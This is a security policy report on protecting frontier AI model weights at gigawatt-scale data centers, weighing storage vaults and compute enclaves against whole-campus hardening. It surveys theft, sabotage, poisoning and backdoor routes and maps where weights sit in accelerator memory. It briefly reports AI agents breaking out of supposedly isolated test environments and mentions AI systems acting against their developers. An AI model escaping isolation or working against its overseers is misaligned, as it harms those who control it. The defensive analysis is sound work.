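# Small Secure Enclaves or Whole-Campus Hardening for AI Model Weights at Gigawatt Sites

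## The two designs and what they protect

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. A developer that wants to keep a foreign intelligence service from copying the weights of a frontier model (one at or near the current limit of AI capability) has to decide where to put its strongest physical protection: guards, reinforced walls, shielding against stray radio emissions and searches at the door. One design puts that protection around a small enclave that holds the weights, their saved copies and the encryption keys. The other, whole-campus hardening, gives every hall of AI chips on the site protection strong enough to withstand a state. At one of the largest sites now in operation, the first design would cover a single room and the second about four million square feet of buildings. The choice depends on whether readable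 weights must sit in the memory of chips all over the site while the developer trains and runs the model.

### Weights, checkpoints and keys

A language model consists of a long sequence of arithmetic operations and the weights they use. Thiergart (2025), in the conference talk *Security*, described the weights as "massive matrices", or very large tables of numbers. During training, software runs enormous amounts of data through the model and gradually adjusts the weights. Inference is using the trained model to answer requests.

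RAND (2024), an American policy research organization, singled out weights for protection because they are the product of all the data, computing time and improvements in method that go into training. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who steals the weights can skip the training and needs only chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of its operations). RAND considered the architecture harder to secure than the weights and perhaps possible to infer from their structure. Thiergart noted that whoever holds the weights can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release.

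Frontier weights take up terabytes. One trillion weights at two bytes each, for example, take up two terabytes. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), counts this size as an advantage for the defender because nobody can memorize terabytes or pass them on in conversation, and it is hard to send them out over a network unnoticed. But two terabytes fit on a single consumer solid-state drive, so size offers less protection against someone who can carry a drive out of the building.

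The finished weights are rarely the only copy. A large training run occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and some of them fail, so the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy from which training can resume. A checkpoint usually contains both the weights and the optimizer state, which is a set of extra numbers kept for each weight, such as running averages of its recent adjustments. The training software uses these numbers to work out the next adjustment, and they often take up several times as much space as the weights. A thief needs only the weights to run the model, but would want the whole checkpoint to continue training it. Because the developer saves checkpoints regularly, one training run leaves many copies of nearly the same secret in storage. RAND listed additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways an attacker can bypass a security system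 altogether.

Encryption is the usual protection for stored copies. It makes a file unreadable without the key, and a key is tiny, commonly 32 bytes. A developer can therefore keep terabytes of encrypted weights on ordinary drives and focus on protecting the keys. RAND's recommendations start with best-effort encryption, go on to a central system that holds all the keys, and at the strictest level rule out any other way to recover a key.

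Encrypted weights are harder to protect when the developer uses them. Ordinary chips compute on readable numbers, so the system must first decrypt the weights, and a readable copy then exists wherever the chips are. Confidential computing reduces this exposure with hardware that isolates and encrypts data in use, and that proves which code it is running before it receives any keys. One of the main uncertainties in choosing between the two designs is how far to trust this hardware against an attacker who has physical access to it.

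### What a gigawatt campus contains

These chips are accelerators, processors such as GPUs (graphics processing units) or Google's TPUs that do the arithmetic of training and inference. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how a data center arranges them. As an accelerator computes, it reads the model weights from high-bandwidth memory (the accelerator memory), which also holds other data. Very fast links join the accelerators within a rack, and a second high-speed network joins the racks. Guo and Tomlinson assign all this to a "computing zone" and put the drives that hold datasets and models in a separate "data storage zone". The largest models do not fit in one accelerator's memory, so a group of accelerators divides the weights among its members. A group that holds one complete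 working copy is called a model replica, and a big site can run many of them side by side.

The best-documented site of this size is in Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe has been building a campus for OpenAI and Oracle since June 2024. The planned campus has eight buildings, about 4 million square feet of space and 1.2 gigawatts of power capacity (Crusoe, 2025). *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that the land covers 1,000 acres and that the two buildings open in March 2026 were running both training and inference.

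Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a profile the research group compiled from satellite images, permits and company statements, puts the computing equipment at 103 megawatts per building, or 824 megawatts for all eight, and the capital cost at $31.2 billion. The 1.2 gigawatts also include cooling, lighting and other overheads. Oracle said on September 10, 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two will be operating by about the start of November.

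Crusoe's announcement gave each building room for up to 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s", but an NVL72 is a whole rack with 72 GPUs. With 50,000 racks in a building, each would get about two kilowatts for computing, which is far too little. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) interprets the figure as 50,000 GPUs per building. That would mean roughly 700 racks per building, and about 5,600 racks and 400,000 GPUs across the campus.

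Several companies share the campus. Oracle owns the chips, OpenAI uses them, and Crusoe builds the halls on a site owned by Lancium. The campus also has a 350-megawatt gas plant. *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that Crusoe is building two more buildings and a 900-megawatt power plant next door for Microsoft, which would bring the combined complex to ten buildings and 2.1 gigawatts. Hardening a campus like this would require agreement from several owners and tenants, and a competitor's construction crews might be working next door.

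### Two intuitions and two kinds of enclave

The case for a small enclave is that it has little hardware to protect. If the weights of a frontier model fit on a few drives and the keys fit on a chip, a developer can afford to surround them with almost any protection. A room built to the standards governments use for secret intelligence costs very little next to a $31 billion campus, and only a handful of people ever need to enter it.

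The case for hardening the whole campus starts from the accelerators. The 5,600 racks exist to load the weights and compute with them. If each replica holds a readable copy, the weights are not only in the guarded room but also in the halls, where technicians replace failed parts every day. An intelligence service would then target the racks instead of the room, and the developer would have spent its money protecting the wrong place.

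Both arguments are sound within limits, but they often address different designs because "enclave" can mean two things. A storage vault is a small, heavily protected room for stored weights, checkpoints and keys, without the accelerators that train the model. A compute enclave is an isolated, heavily protected zone that includes every accelerator that loads the protected weights.

RAND's 2024 recommendations for its highest security level would keep weights in something close to a storage vault, with no connection to the outside world and rules that stop even approved staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. But this applies "except for production use", and commercial developers use their weights in production all day. RAND wrote that supporting production models at this level needs more research. It proposed new tamper-resistant devices with an interface specialized for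 machine learning, modeled on those that banks and others use to guard cryptographic keys.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) uses "enclave" in the other sense, to mean a compute enclave. Its "Weight Enclave" includes every system that needs direct access to the weights of a covered model, which is one its developer has designated as needing the highest protection. Training, inference, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and research on the model's internal workings all take place inside the enclave, and the definition does not require it to be small.

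The size of the compute enclave depends on how many accelerators load the protected weights. If a developer at Abilene ran its one covered model in a single building and used the other seven for less sensitive work, the enclave would hold up to 50,000 GPUs in nearly half a million square feet, an eighth of the computing on the campus. If a training run for the same model used all eight buildings, the enclave would include all eight and differ from whole-campus hardening mainly in leaving out offices, the power plant and other places where no weights go.

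Much of the disagreement about enclaves comes from confusing storage vaults with compute enclaves. A storage vault costs little compared with the campus, but a compute enclave can add substantially to the campus's cost. A compute enclave by definition keeps readable weights out of ordinary halls. A storage vault does so only if the accelerators outside it can compute without readable weights, or can protect the weights in their own memory well enough to resist a state attacker. A proposal that assumes the price of a vault and the security of a compute enclave therefore describes neither design.

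### The security levels and who works on the highest

The usual scale for rating protection comes from the same 2024 RAND report. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, estimates which attackers could carry out each, and defines five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks that it should stop | Examples of RAND's measures for weights and buildings |
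|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Best-effort encryption; a cloud provider's ordinary data center |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professional hackers | Weights only on servers; keys in a key management system; guarded buildings |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Dedicated devices for weights; sweeps for intruders and unauthorized devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state cyber institutions | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing |
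| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; protection equal to that for top secret intelligence |

RAND defines systems at the four lower levels as ones that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but for SL5 it requires only that someone could plausibly claim this of the system. The experts RAND interviewed agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND presented the measures as a starting point for security teams, not a complete standard, and concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 at the time. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated, from her own contacts rather than published evidence, that most frontier developers were finishing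 SL2 and moving toward SL3.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, is the main group now working on SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* names Thiergart and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, as the task force's leaders. The task force's technical side has about 100 members from AI developers, government security and data center companies. The group published its draft standard in March 2026. It wants American developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. According to MATS, a research training program, the team is also building prototypes of SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier developers.

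RAND, which defined SL5, has since designed a facility to meet it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, describes a purpose-built SL5 facility that its authors believe operators could build today with proven technology. This view is much more hopeful than RAND's in 2024, but it concerns a narrower task. The facility runs models that are already trained, with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

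Policy institutes have urged government to take part. IAPS wants a security standard specific to AI data centers, introduced in stages that lead up to protection against the most capable states. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards still do not define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), Nevo proposes that the US government first build small pilot facilities for inference and then full-scale SL5 sites, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. NIST's July 2026 draft is a step toward a standard, but Guo and Tomlinson limit it to the computing environment and leave the site perimeter and buildings to a companion effort.

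Buildings are the hardest part for developers to postpone. The draft SL5 standard puts construction and hardware purchases first because nobody can retrofit them at short notice, and data halls are being built quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the first building at Abilene took about 16 months from land clearing to full operation. A developer may therefore have to choose between the two designs before it knows which models the site will run.

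The developer first decides which losses it must prevent, since a perimeter against theft alone can be smaller than one that must also stop sabotage. It then traces where the weights are, in storage and in accelerator memory, during training and daily use. If readable copies are spread across the campus, the developer considers whether technical measures can shrink the protected area, either by letting accelerators compute without readable weights or by making each accelerator secure enough to hold them. Whatever area remains needs hardened walls, so the developer next considers how to build them. Cost comes last because it depends on how many accelerators must be inside the enclave.

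## Deciding which losses the perimeter must prevent

An attacker might copy the weights, sabotage or destroy the site, steal the developer's training methods, or secretly alter the model. A perimeter that stops a spy from carrying out a copy of the weights may do little against someone who wants to shut the site down. A storage vault helps against copying and some kinds of tampering but does almost nothing to prevent the other losses.

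### The attacker at SL5

Thiergart and colleagues define the SL5 attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The operation can also use a state's infrastructure and the access that state has built up over decades. A $1 billion budget is about 3 percent of the capital cost of the Abilene campus, so stealing a model would cost a state far less than building a site to train one.

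The budget probably understates what a state can do because, as RAND pointed out, a method of attack costs much less to use on another target once the state has paid to develop it. A team of 1,000 would not strain a large intelligence service either. RAND cited 2023 testimony in which the FBI's director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Still, RAND counts only a handful of operations as top priority, whereas it thinks leading states can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year.

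Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a developer close to fully automating its own AI research. They expect rival states to want such a system or to want to stop anyone else from having it. A state that only wants to stop a rival can succeed without stealing anything, so the draft SL5 standard aims to protect secrets, prevent tampering with models and data, and keep systems running. RAND's 2024 levels deal only with theft of the weights, so a site could adopt all of RAND's SL5 measures and still be easy to sabotage.

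### Physical ways in

RAND listed seven physical routes to the weights, and several of them are cheap. An intruder can pose as an employee or a customer, or get a job with a cleaning or maintenance firm. The job only has to give access to the room where the sensitive machines are, not involve working on them. In one of RAND's examples, attackers posing as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London installed devices that record keystrokes to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

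An attacker can also leave a device for someone else to plug in. RAND found an $80 USB drive that types commands into a computer and a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip for remote control. In 2008, malware infected US Department of Defense computers from a drive that someone had found in a parking lot on a base in the Middle East. Encryption alone does not stop this attack, because a planted device can wait until an authorized user types a password or opens the files.

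Two of the routes avoid the guards. Attackers can target staff devices in homes, hotel rooms and airports, which no perimeter at the data center covers. They can also hack the electronic locks and cameras that protect the building. RAND described a group that broke into hundreds of thousands of Verkada security cameras, and noted that an intruder could use such access to find blind spots.

Someone who reaches a tamper-resistant chip still has to get the secrets out of it. Known methods include freezing memory with liquid nitrogen so that keys remain readable after a restart, removing a chip's cover, disturbing its clock or voltage, and firing a laser at a transistor. RAND thought that probably only large organizations that carry out physical attacks at scale, including capable states, would develop these skills.

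The remaining routes are an armed break-in and a military takeover. At a data center in Chicago, robbers incapacitated the guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of servers. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

These examples show what is possible but give little evidence of how often it happens. The experts RAND interviewed gave very different estimates of how feasible physical attacks are, and they disagreed more about states than about weaker attackers. Many of the national security experts among them said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

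Walls and guards also address only a small part of the threat. Guo and Tomlinson group the threats and challenges for AI data centers under 14 headings. Many concern attacks through the network or the supply chain: malicious prompts, floods of requests, poisoned datasets, compromised hardware and software suppliers, customers who share the same machines, and the cables that link data centers. Others cover faulty chips, record-keeping for regulators, and the scale of the sites. Physical protection helps mainly against insiders and people who tamper with equipment on site.

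Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders because agents can act on their own. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems while running in tests that were supposed to be isolated. Physical walls do not prevent losses that happen over the network.

### Copying the weights

A storage vault is most useful against theft of stored copies. Because few people enter it, someone posing as a cleaner or a bribed technician has little chance of getting near the drives. Some experts RAND interviewed thought that weights could not be secure unless access was cut to the low tens of people, though others considered this unnecessary or impractical. A vault can operate with a staff that small, but a campus needs more people to repair its thousands of racks.

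Shielding a vault against stray emissions also makes sense because keys are small enough to steal this way. Many experts think a machine's emissions carry data too slowly for an attacker to collect terabytes of weights, but RAND cited researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with about $3,000 of equipment.

The vault does not protect readable copies of the weights in ordinary halls, which an intruder can reach by the same physical routes. A compute enclave and whole-campus hardening both keep intruders away from those copies. But guards in every hall do not isolate the network, so a developer that hardens the campus has to isolate the network separately.

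None of these designs stops someone from learning about a model by using it. Guo and Tomlinson describe distillation, in which an attacker sends a model large numbers of queries and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. An attacker may also be able to work out some of the actual weights this way. RAND cited researchers who recovered one component of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access, but its experts' views on extracting whole models ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". A developer can avoid attacks by customers by keeping the model for internal use, as one automating its own research might. If it sells access, it has to monitor and limit queries whichever design it chooses.

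### Sabotage and destruction

An attacker can stop the work without reaching any weights. Guo and Tomlinson note that attacks on a data center's power and cooling can interrupt service. At Abilene, the targets would include the gas plant as well as the computing buildings.

Large training runs are fragile even without an attacker. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly at the biggest sites, and one server's failure can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks. Some faulty chips produce wrong results without triggering an error. A careful saboteur could therefore cause considerable delay with damage that looks like ordinary breakdowns.

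Stuxnet, the best-known case of sabotage at a guarded site, was malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. RAND cited Yahoo News reporting that the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant with a USB device, after compromising five of the plant's suppliers. A gigawatt campus depends on many more outside mechanics, and those who service the cooling may never enter a room that holds weights.

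A storage vault cannot prevent any of this. At best it preserves the latest checkpoint, so the developer can resume training if it has another site of similar size. Replacing a destroyed site would be slow, since Abilene's first building took about 16 months. A compute enclave keeps saboteurs away from the accelerators inside it, but it may still rely on power and cooling from outside. Whole-campus hardening protects more of the computing, as well as the power and cooling if the perimeter includes them.

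Even a hardened campus offers limited protection against open military force. Strong walls and armed guards can delay soldiers until help arrives, but they would not save a site from missiles or keep it running after an attacker cut its power lines. RAND thought a military takeover would not be very difficult for a state, but would come at enormous cost and probably provoke serious retaliation. It also warned that foreign militaries might attack frontier models that become strategically important, as one has already attacked a nuclear power plant in Ukraine. A private developer can do little to deter such an attack, so this part of the problem falls to governments.

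Spreading the work over several sites would make each site less critical, but it would also make theft harder to prevent, because long-distance links give attackers more places to intercept data. Thiergart and colleagues keep each enclave within a single facility and limit how fast data can leave it, accepting that this may make training across distant sites infeasible. A developer that follows their design would put more of its work in one place, so an attack on that building would do more harm.

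### Theft of training methods

Training methods are hard to contain because people need to know them to do their jobs. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied how to protect algorithmic insights, their term for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include new model designs, ways to clean data, fine-tuning techniques, and tricks for running a model faster. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing a language model needed to reach a given level of performance.

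A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are only one model. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterward, if the thief has enough chips, data and skilled engineers. For a state with its own AI industry, the methods may be worth more than the weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in its developers' memories. An attacker can copy the code, steal the document or get a developer to talk. Some of the most valuable ideas are also short. Participants in the study's workshop said that someone could give away the attention mechanism, a central part of modern language models, in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

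The study's participants, 20 experts in AI and security, rated human intelligence (recruiting or deceiving people with access) as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. These ratings are informed judgments, not counts of actual thefts, but they are plausible because persuading a researcher to talk requires no special equipment.

A storage vault can hold an archive of the code, but researchers need working copies elsewhere. Much of the research also takes place outside a compute enclave. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside their enclave and have AI models run research experiments in a wider protected network. That network can include offices in cities such as San Francisco, which must meet the same physical standards. Hardening every hall of a Texas campus would not protect laptops or conversations in a California office.

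Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose compartmentalization, or dividing up knowledge so that few people and machines hold all of it. At the highest security levels, this would require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, communication and remote work. They expect these measures to interfere with research more than protecting the weights would. A developer could reasonably choose a lower security level for its methods than for its weights, but it would still need to protect the weights, because they can reveal some of the methods behind them. Most of the burden of protecting methods falls on the research staff, so the risk of losing methods gives a developer little reason to prefer one data center design over another.

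### Tampering with the model

Instead of stealing a model, an attacker can alter it so that it performs badly or contains a backdoor, a hidden flaw the attacker can trigger later. A storage vault protects finished weights and checkpoints from changes and gives the developer a trusted copy to compare with the weights in use. It cannot correct changes an attacker made before the weights arrived.

Training data is the hardest route to close because a developer has to bring in so much of it. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area for automated screening, with people reviewing what the software flags. They concede that the best available defenses are inadequate against sophisticated attackers, so poisoned data could still compromise a model inside the vault.

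Attackers can also tamper with the machines. Guo and Tomlinson consider attacks on firmware, the basic software built into chips and servers, among the most significant threats to AI data centers. Because firmware runs beneath the operating system, malicious changes to it can remain after a technician reinstalls the software or replaces the disk. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research in which attackers substantially reduced a model's accuracy by disturbing the contents of a GPU's memory.

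A compute enclave keeps intruders away from the machines that hold the model, and the SL5 version accepts only tested and signed code. Whole-campus hardening extends physical protection to every hall, including halls that run other models, but it does not control what code the machines run. Neither design helps if someone compromised a chip before delivery, so the developer also has to check its suppliers and inspect the equipment.

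### Matching the perimeter to the aim

Thiergart and colleagues base their building requirements on the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They write that the applicable rules depend on whether the developer is mainly concerned with theft of weights and keys or also with sabotage, theft of methods and "autonomy threats", meaning AI systems that act against their developer. They do not sort the rules by these concerns, so a developer cannot yet look up which rules it could leave out.

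The aim also determines how much of the site needs protection. A developer that has to keep computing during an attack must protect every hall it cannot do without, along with that hall's power and cooling, even if readable weights never enter the hall.

| Loss | Storage vault | Compute enclave | Whole-campus hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Protects stored copies and keys, but not readable copies in ordinary halls | Protects stored copies and those in accelerator memory; does not stop imitation through queries | Keeps intruders from copies in every hall; needs separate network isolation |
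| Sabotage or destruction | Can preserve a checkpoint, but no computing capacity | Keeps saboteurs from the accelerators inside; power and cooling may be outside | Protects every hall, and power and cooling if the perimeter includes them; limited against military force |
| Theft of training methods | Protects archived code only | Protects code inside; does not cover offices or what staff know | Protects code on the campus; does not cover other offices or what staff know |
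| Tampering with the model | Protects stored weights and checkpoints from changes | Also protects running copies and machines; does not stop poisoned data or compromised parts | Keeps intruders from machines in every hall; does not stop poisoned data, compromised parts or network attacks |

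## Tracing where the weights are during training and use

On ordinary hardware, every accelerator that trains or runs a model holds readable weights in its memory. In a large training run, each accelerator typically holds less than a hundredth of the model, but the accelerators in each replica together hold a complete copy. If the Abilene campus used all of its roughly 400,000 GPUs for one covered model, it would hold well over a thousand copies. Some of the work on a campus never loads the covered model, so the developer can still choose which accelerators work on it.

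### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle many thousands of times. The software sends a batch of text, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words), through the model. In this forward pass, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and sends the results to the next layer. The last layer predicts the next token at each position, and the software measures the error.

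The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse order. For every weight it calculates a gradient, which shows how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger. This calculation uses the weights again, so an accelerator either keeps them after the forward pass or reloads them.

Each replica has worked on a different part of the batch, so the replicas now exchange their gradients and average them. Then the optimizer adjusts the weights. For Adam, a widely used optimizer, the adjustment is roughly:

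new weight = old weight − learning rate × m / √v

Here m is a running average of that weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. Every replica ends the step with the same new weights and starts on the next batch.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained Llama 3 405B, an old but unusually well-documented model with 405 billion weights. Each training step used about 16 million tokens and, at the speed Meta reported, would have taken about six seconds. The weights therefore changed about every six seconds, but the accelerators held readable weights for nearly all of that time.

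### How developers divide the weights

Training takes far more memory than one accelerator has. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), NVIDIA estimates that Llama 3 405B needs 810 GB for the weights, 4,860 GB for the optimizer state, 1,620 GB for the gradients and 5,575 GB for the intermediate results of the forward pass. The total of nearly 13 terabytes would fill about 160 of the 80 GB GPUs that Meta used. Developers can divide this load in several ways, and their choice determines which weights an intruder would find in a given chip.

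In data parallelism, the simplest method, every accelerator holds the whole model throughout the run and works on different data. Frontier models are too big to fit on one accelerator, so developers use other methods to split each replica's weights across several accelerators and apply data parallelism across the replicas.

Tensor parallelism cuts the large tables of weights into slices. Each accelerator holds one slice of every layer assigned to its group and keeps it throughout the run. The accelerators must combine their partial results many times per step, so developers usually keep each group inside one server, where the links are fastest.

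Pipeline parallelism assigns whole layers to different accelerators, which pass results along in sequence. Meta divided the 126 layers of Llama 3 405B into 16 stages of seven or eight layers. An accelerator keeps its own stage's weights for the whole run and never needs those of another stage.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which many developers now use. Layers in these models contain many sub-networks called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Each accelerator holds several complete experts, plus weights for other parts of its layers. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on optimizers, calculates this split for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with 384 experts per layer. In the first stage of its pipeline, 16 GPUs share three such layers, so each GPU holds 72 experts that no other GPU in its replica has.

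Full sharding goes further by permanently storing only a fraction of the weights on each accelerator. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes how each accelerator fetches the rest from other accelerators before it computes. It can discard the fetched weights as soon as it has finished with a layer, so someone who read its memory once would get little more than its own fraction and a layer or two. But if a developer uses full sharding without tensor or pipeline parallelism, every weight passes through every accelerator during each step. Malicious software on a single chip could then record the whole model in seconds, if it had somewhere to store the data.

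Meta combined full sharding with the tensor and pipeline methods, so each GPU fetched from other GPUs only the weights for its own tensor slice of its own pipeline stage. The GPU kept those weights from the forward pass until the backward pass to avoid fetching them twice. Such combinations are typical, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a survey of these techniques.

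Sharding also puts weights on the network. The tensor, pipeline and expert methods mostly send intermediate results between chips, while data parallelism sends gradients. When accelerators split the optimizer state or the weights among themselves, they must send each other updated weights at every step. If this traffic is unencrypted, an intruder who tapped enough cables could copy the weights without opening a server. Thiergart and colleagues require encryption on all links between accelerators in their enclave.

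### Two published layouts

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs. Tensor parallelism divided each layer among 8 GPUs and the pipeline had 16 stages, so one replica took up 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs, each holding about 6.3 GB of the 810 GB of weights. At 16,384 GPUs, the run held 128 complete copies of the weights in one building.

Meta kept each tensor-parallel group within a server of eight GPUs, so each server held one pipeline stage, or about 51 GB of weights. A complete copy was spread across sixteen servers, which at two servers per rack took up eight of about a thousand racks.

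In a later phase, Meta trained on much longer texts and divided each text among 16 GPUs. This method, called context parallelism, splits the text but not the weights. The number of data-parallel groups fell from 128 to 8, but each group now contained 16 copies of the weights, so the building still held 128 copies.

*Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes the training layout for a model with 1.04 trillion weights. Each copy of the model was split across 256 GPUs in 32 servers, using 16 pipeline stages and 16-way expert parallelism. The weights and a gradient buffer took up about 6 TB across those GPUs, including about 2 TB for the weights alone, or 8 GB per GPU. The team could train on any multiple of 32 servers, and each additional 32 would hold another complete copy of the weights.

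Both developers released their weights, so nobody needs to steal these models. Developers of closed models publish few such details, but they face the same memory limits and often use the same chips, so their layouts probably differ from these mainly in the numbers. With 256 GPUs per replica, 400,000 GPUs would hold about 1,560 copies. If each replica occupied a single 72-GPU rack, they would hold about 5,600.

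As GPU memory grows, each copy of a model tends to occupy fewer chips. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a model trained on GPUs with 141 GB of memory each, compared with 80 GB for Llama 3. Its developers advise turning off pipeline parallelism when memory allows and the batch is small, because training then runs faster. Without pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a larger share of the model, so a thief needs to reach fewer chips.

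### What each piece of hardware holds

For a model with one trillion weights, training with Adam typically adds a 32-bit master copy (4 TB) and Adam's two running averages (8 TB) to the 2 TB of 16-bit weights. The total is about 14 TB, close to the 13.8 TB that *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* reported for a checkpoint of a model this size. Gradients add 2 to 4 TB during training, depending on their precision, which brings the total to 16 to 18 TB, not counting intermediate results.

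An NVIDIA GB200 rack, the kind planned for Abilene, has 13.4 TB of memory across 72 GPUs, or about 186 GB each. Eleven of its GPUs could hold one complete copy of the 16-bit weights, and the whole rack could hold six. The rack has almost enough memory for the weights and optimizer state together. The later GB300 rack has about 20 TB.

Many operators compress finished models to run with fewer bits per weight, which shrinks the target further. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), by the Korean company SK Telecom, found that a 4-bit version of its 688-billion-weight model scored within one point of the 8-bit version. At 4 bits each, a trillion weights and their scaling factors take up less than 0.6 TB. The four GB200 GPUs in one server of the rack have that much memory, so a single server could hold a complete, usable copy, though an operator might spread the model over more chips for speed.

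| Hardware | Llama 3 405B in training (2024) | One trillion weights at 4 bits, in use on GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 6.3 GB, 1/128 of the weights | Up to a third of the weights |
| One server | 51 GB, 1/16 of the weights | Room for a complete copy |
| One rack | About 101 GB, 1/8 of the weights | Room for more than 20 copies |
| Checkpoint store | Complete weights and optimizer state, in many versions | Complete weights |

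Stealing an accelerator usually does not give a thief the data in its memory, which is lost soon after the power goes off unless the thief takes special measures such as freezing the chip. An intruder would more likely read the memory while the machine was running, through a planted device or altered firmware. Technicians have many legitimate reasons to open the machines. For example, Meta attributed 148 interruptions of Llama 3's training to faulty GPUs and another 72 to GPU memory.

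A fragment of a model is of little use without the missing layers. But all replicas hold the same weights after each training step, so a thief could combine fragments from different replicas. In Meta's layout, 128 servers held each of the 16 stages, and a thief could have taken each stage from any of its 128 servers, even if the servers chosen were at opposite ends of the building. The thief would have needed only 16 servers, but guards would have had to watch all 2,048 because any of them could have been a target. The pieces would ideally come from the same step, but adjustments become very small late in training, so pieces captured some minutes apart would probably still work together.

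The server's ordinary memory can also contain weights. Applied Compute, which has trained the much larger Kimi K3, keeps the 16-bit weights in GPU memory but moves the 32-bit master weights, running averages and gradients to the host server's memory. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) puts Kimi K3 at about 2.8 trillion weights, so the master copy alone would take up about 11 TB outside the GPUs. Securing only the GPUs would leave this second, more precise copy exposed.

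### Reinforcement learning

After pre-training, the long first phase on ordinary text, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, such as programming problems, and software scores the attempts. Training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. Some accelerators generate attempts with the current weights, while others calculate updates to those weights.

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), separate pools of machines handled training and sampling at the same time. Whenever the training pool finished an update, the software replaced the weights in the sampling pool, and attempts already under way continued with the newer version. The Kimi Team instead switched the same machines back and forth between the two jobs. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a technical commentary on the model, the team's software could send out a complete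 set of new weights in under 30 seconds.

Both pools hold readable weights, so the size of the protected area doesn't depend on how a developer divides accelerators between them. Placing only the training pool in a small enclave would not protect the weights, because the machines generating samples in ordinary halls would also need complete copies of the model. The link between the two pools would also defeat an egress cap, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Sending 2 TB in 30 seconds requires almost 70 GB per second, and anyone who could misuse that connection could steal the model in the same 30 seconds. *When Shards Fly* (2026) proposes making these transfers even faster, which developers have good reason to do.

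Slower updates would ease the conflict but make the samples staler. Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility of reinforcement learning at several sites that exchange updates once a day on physical media, but they call the idea speculative.

In reinforcement learning, the machines that run a model's code and commands don't need its weights. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, isolated containers handled the model's tool calls and enforced time limits. Such machines exchange text with the model, so they could stay outside a compute enclave if the developer accepted the extra traffic across its boundary, though a thief could still learn something from what the model writes.

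### Inference, fine-tuning and evaluation

Inference runs only the forward pass, so it needs no gradients or optimizer state, but it still needs all the weights. This is true even of mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K3 selects only 16 of its 896 experts for a token, but all of them have to be ready in memory because the next token may need a different 16, and the operator cannot know which until the router has chosen.

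Keeping the idle experts in a vault and fetching them when needed would still put readable weights in the halls, and it would be slow. In 192 simulated configurations of Kimi K3, *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* found that communication between GPUs already took 89 percent of the average completion time.

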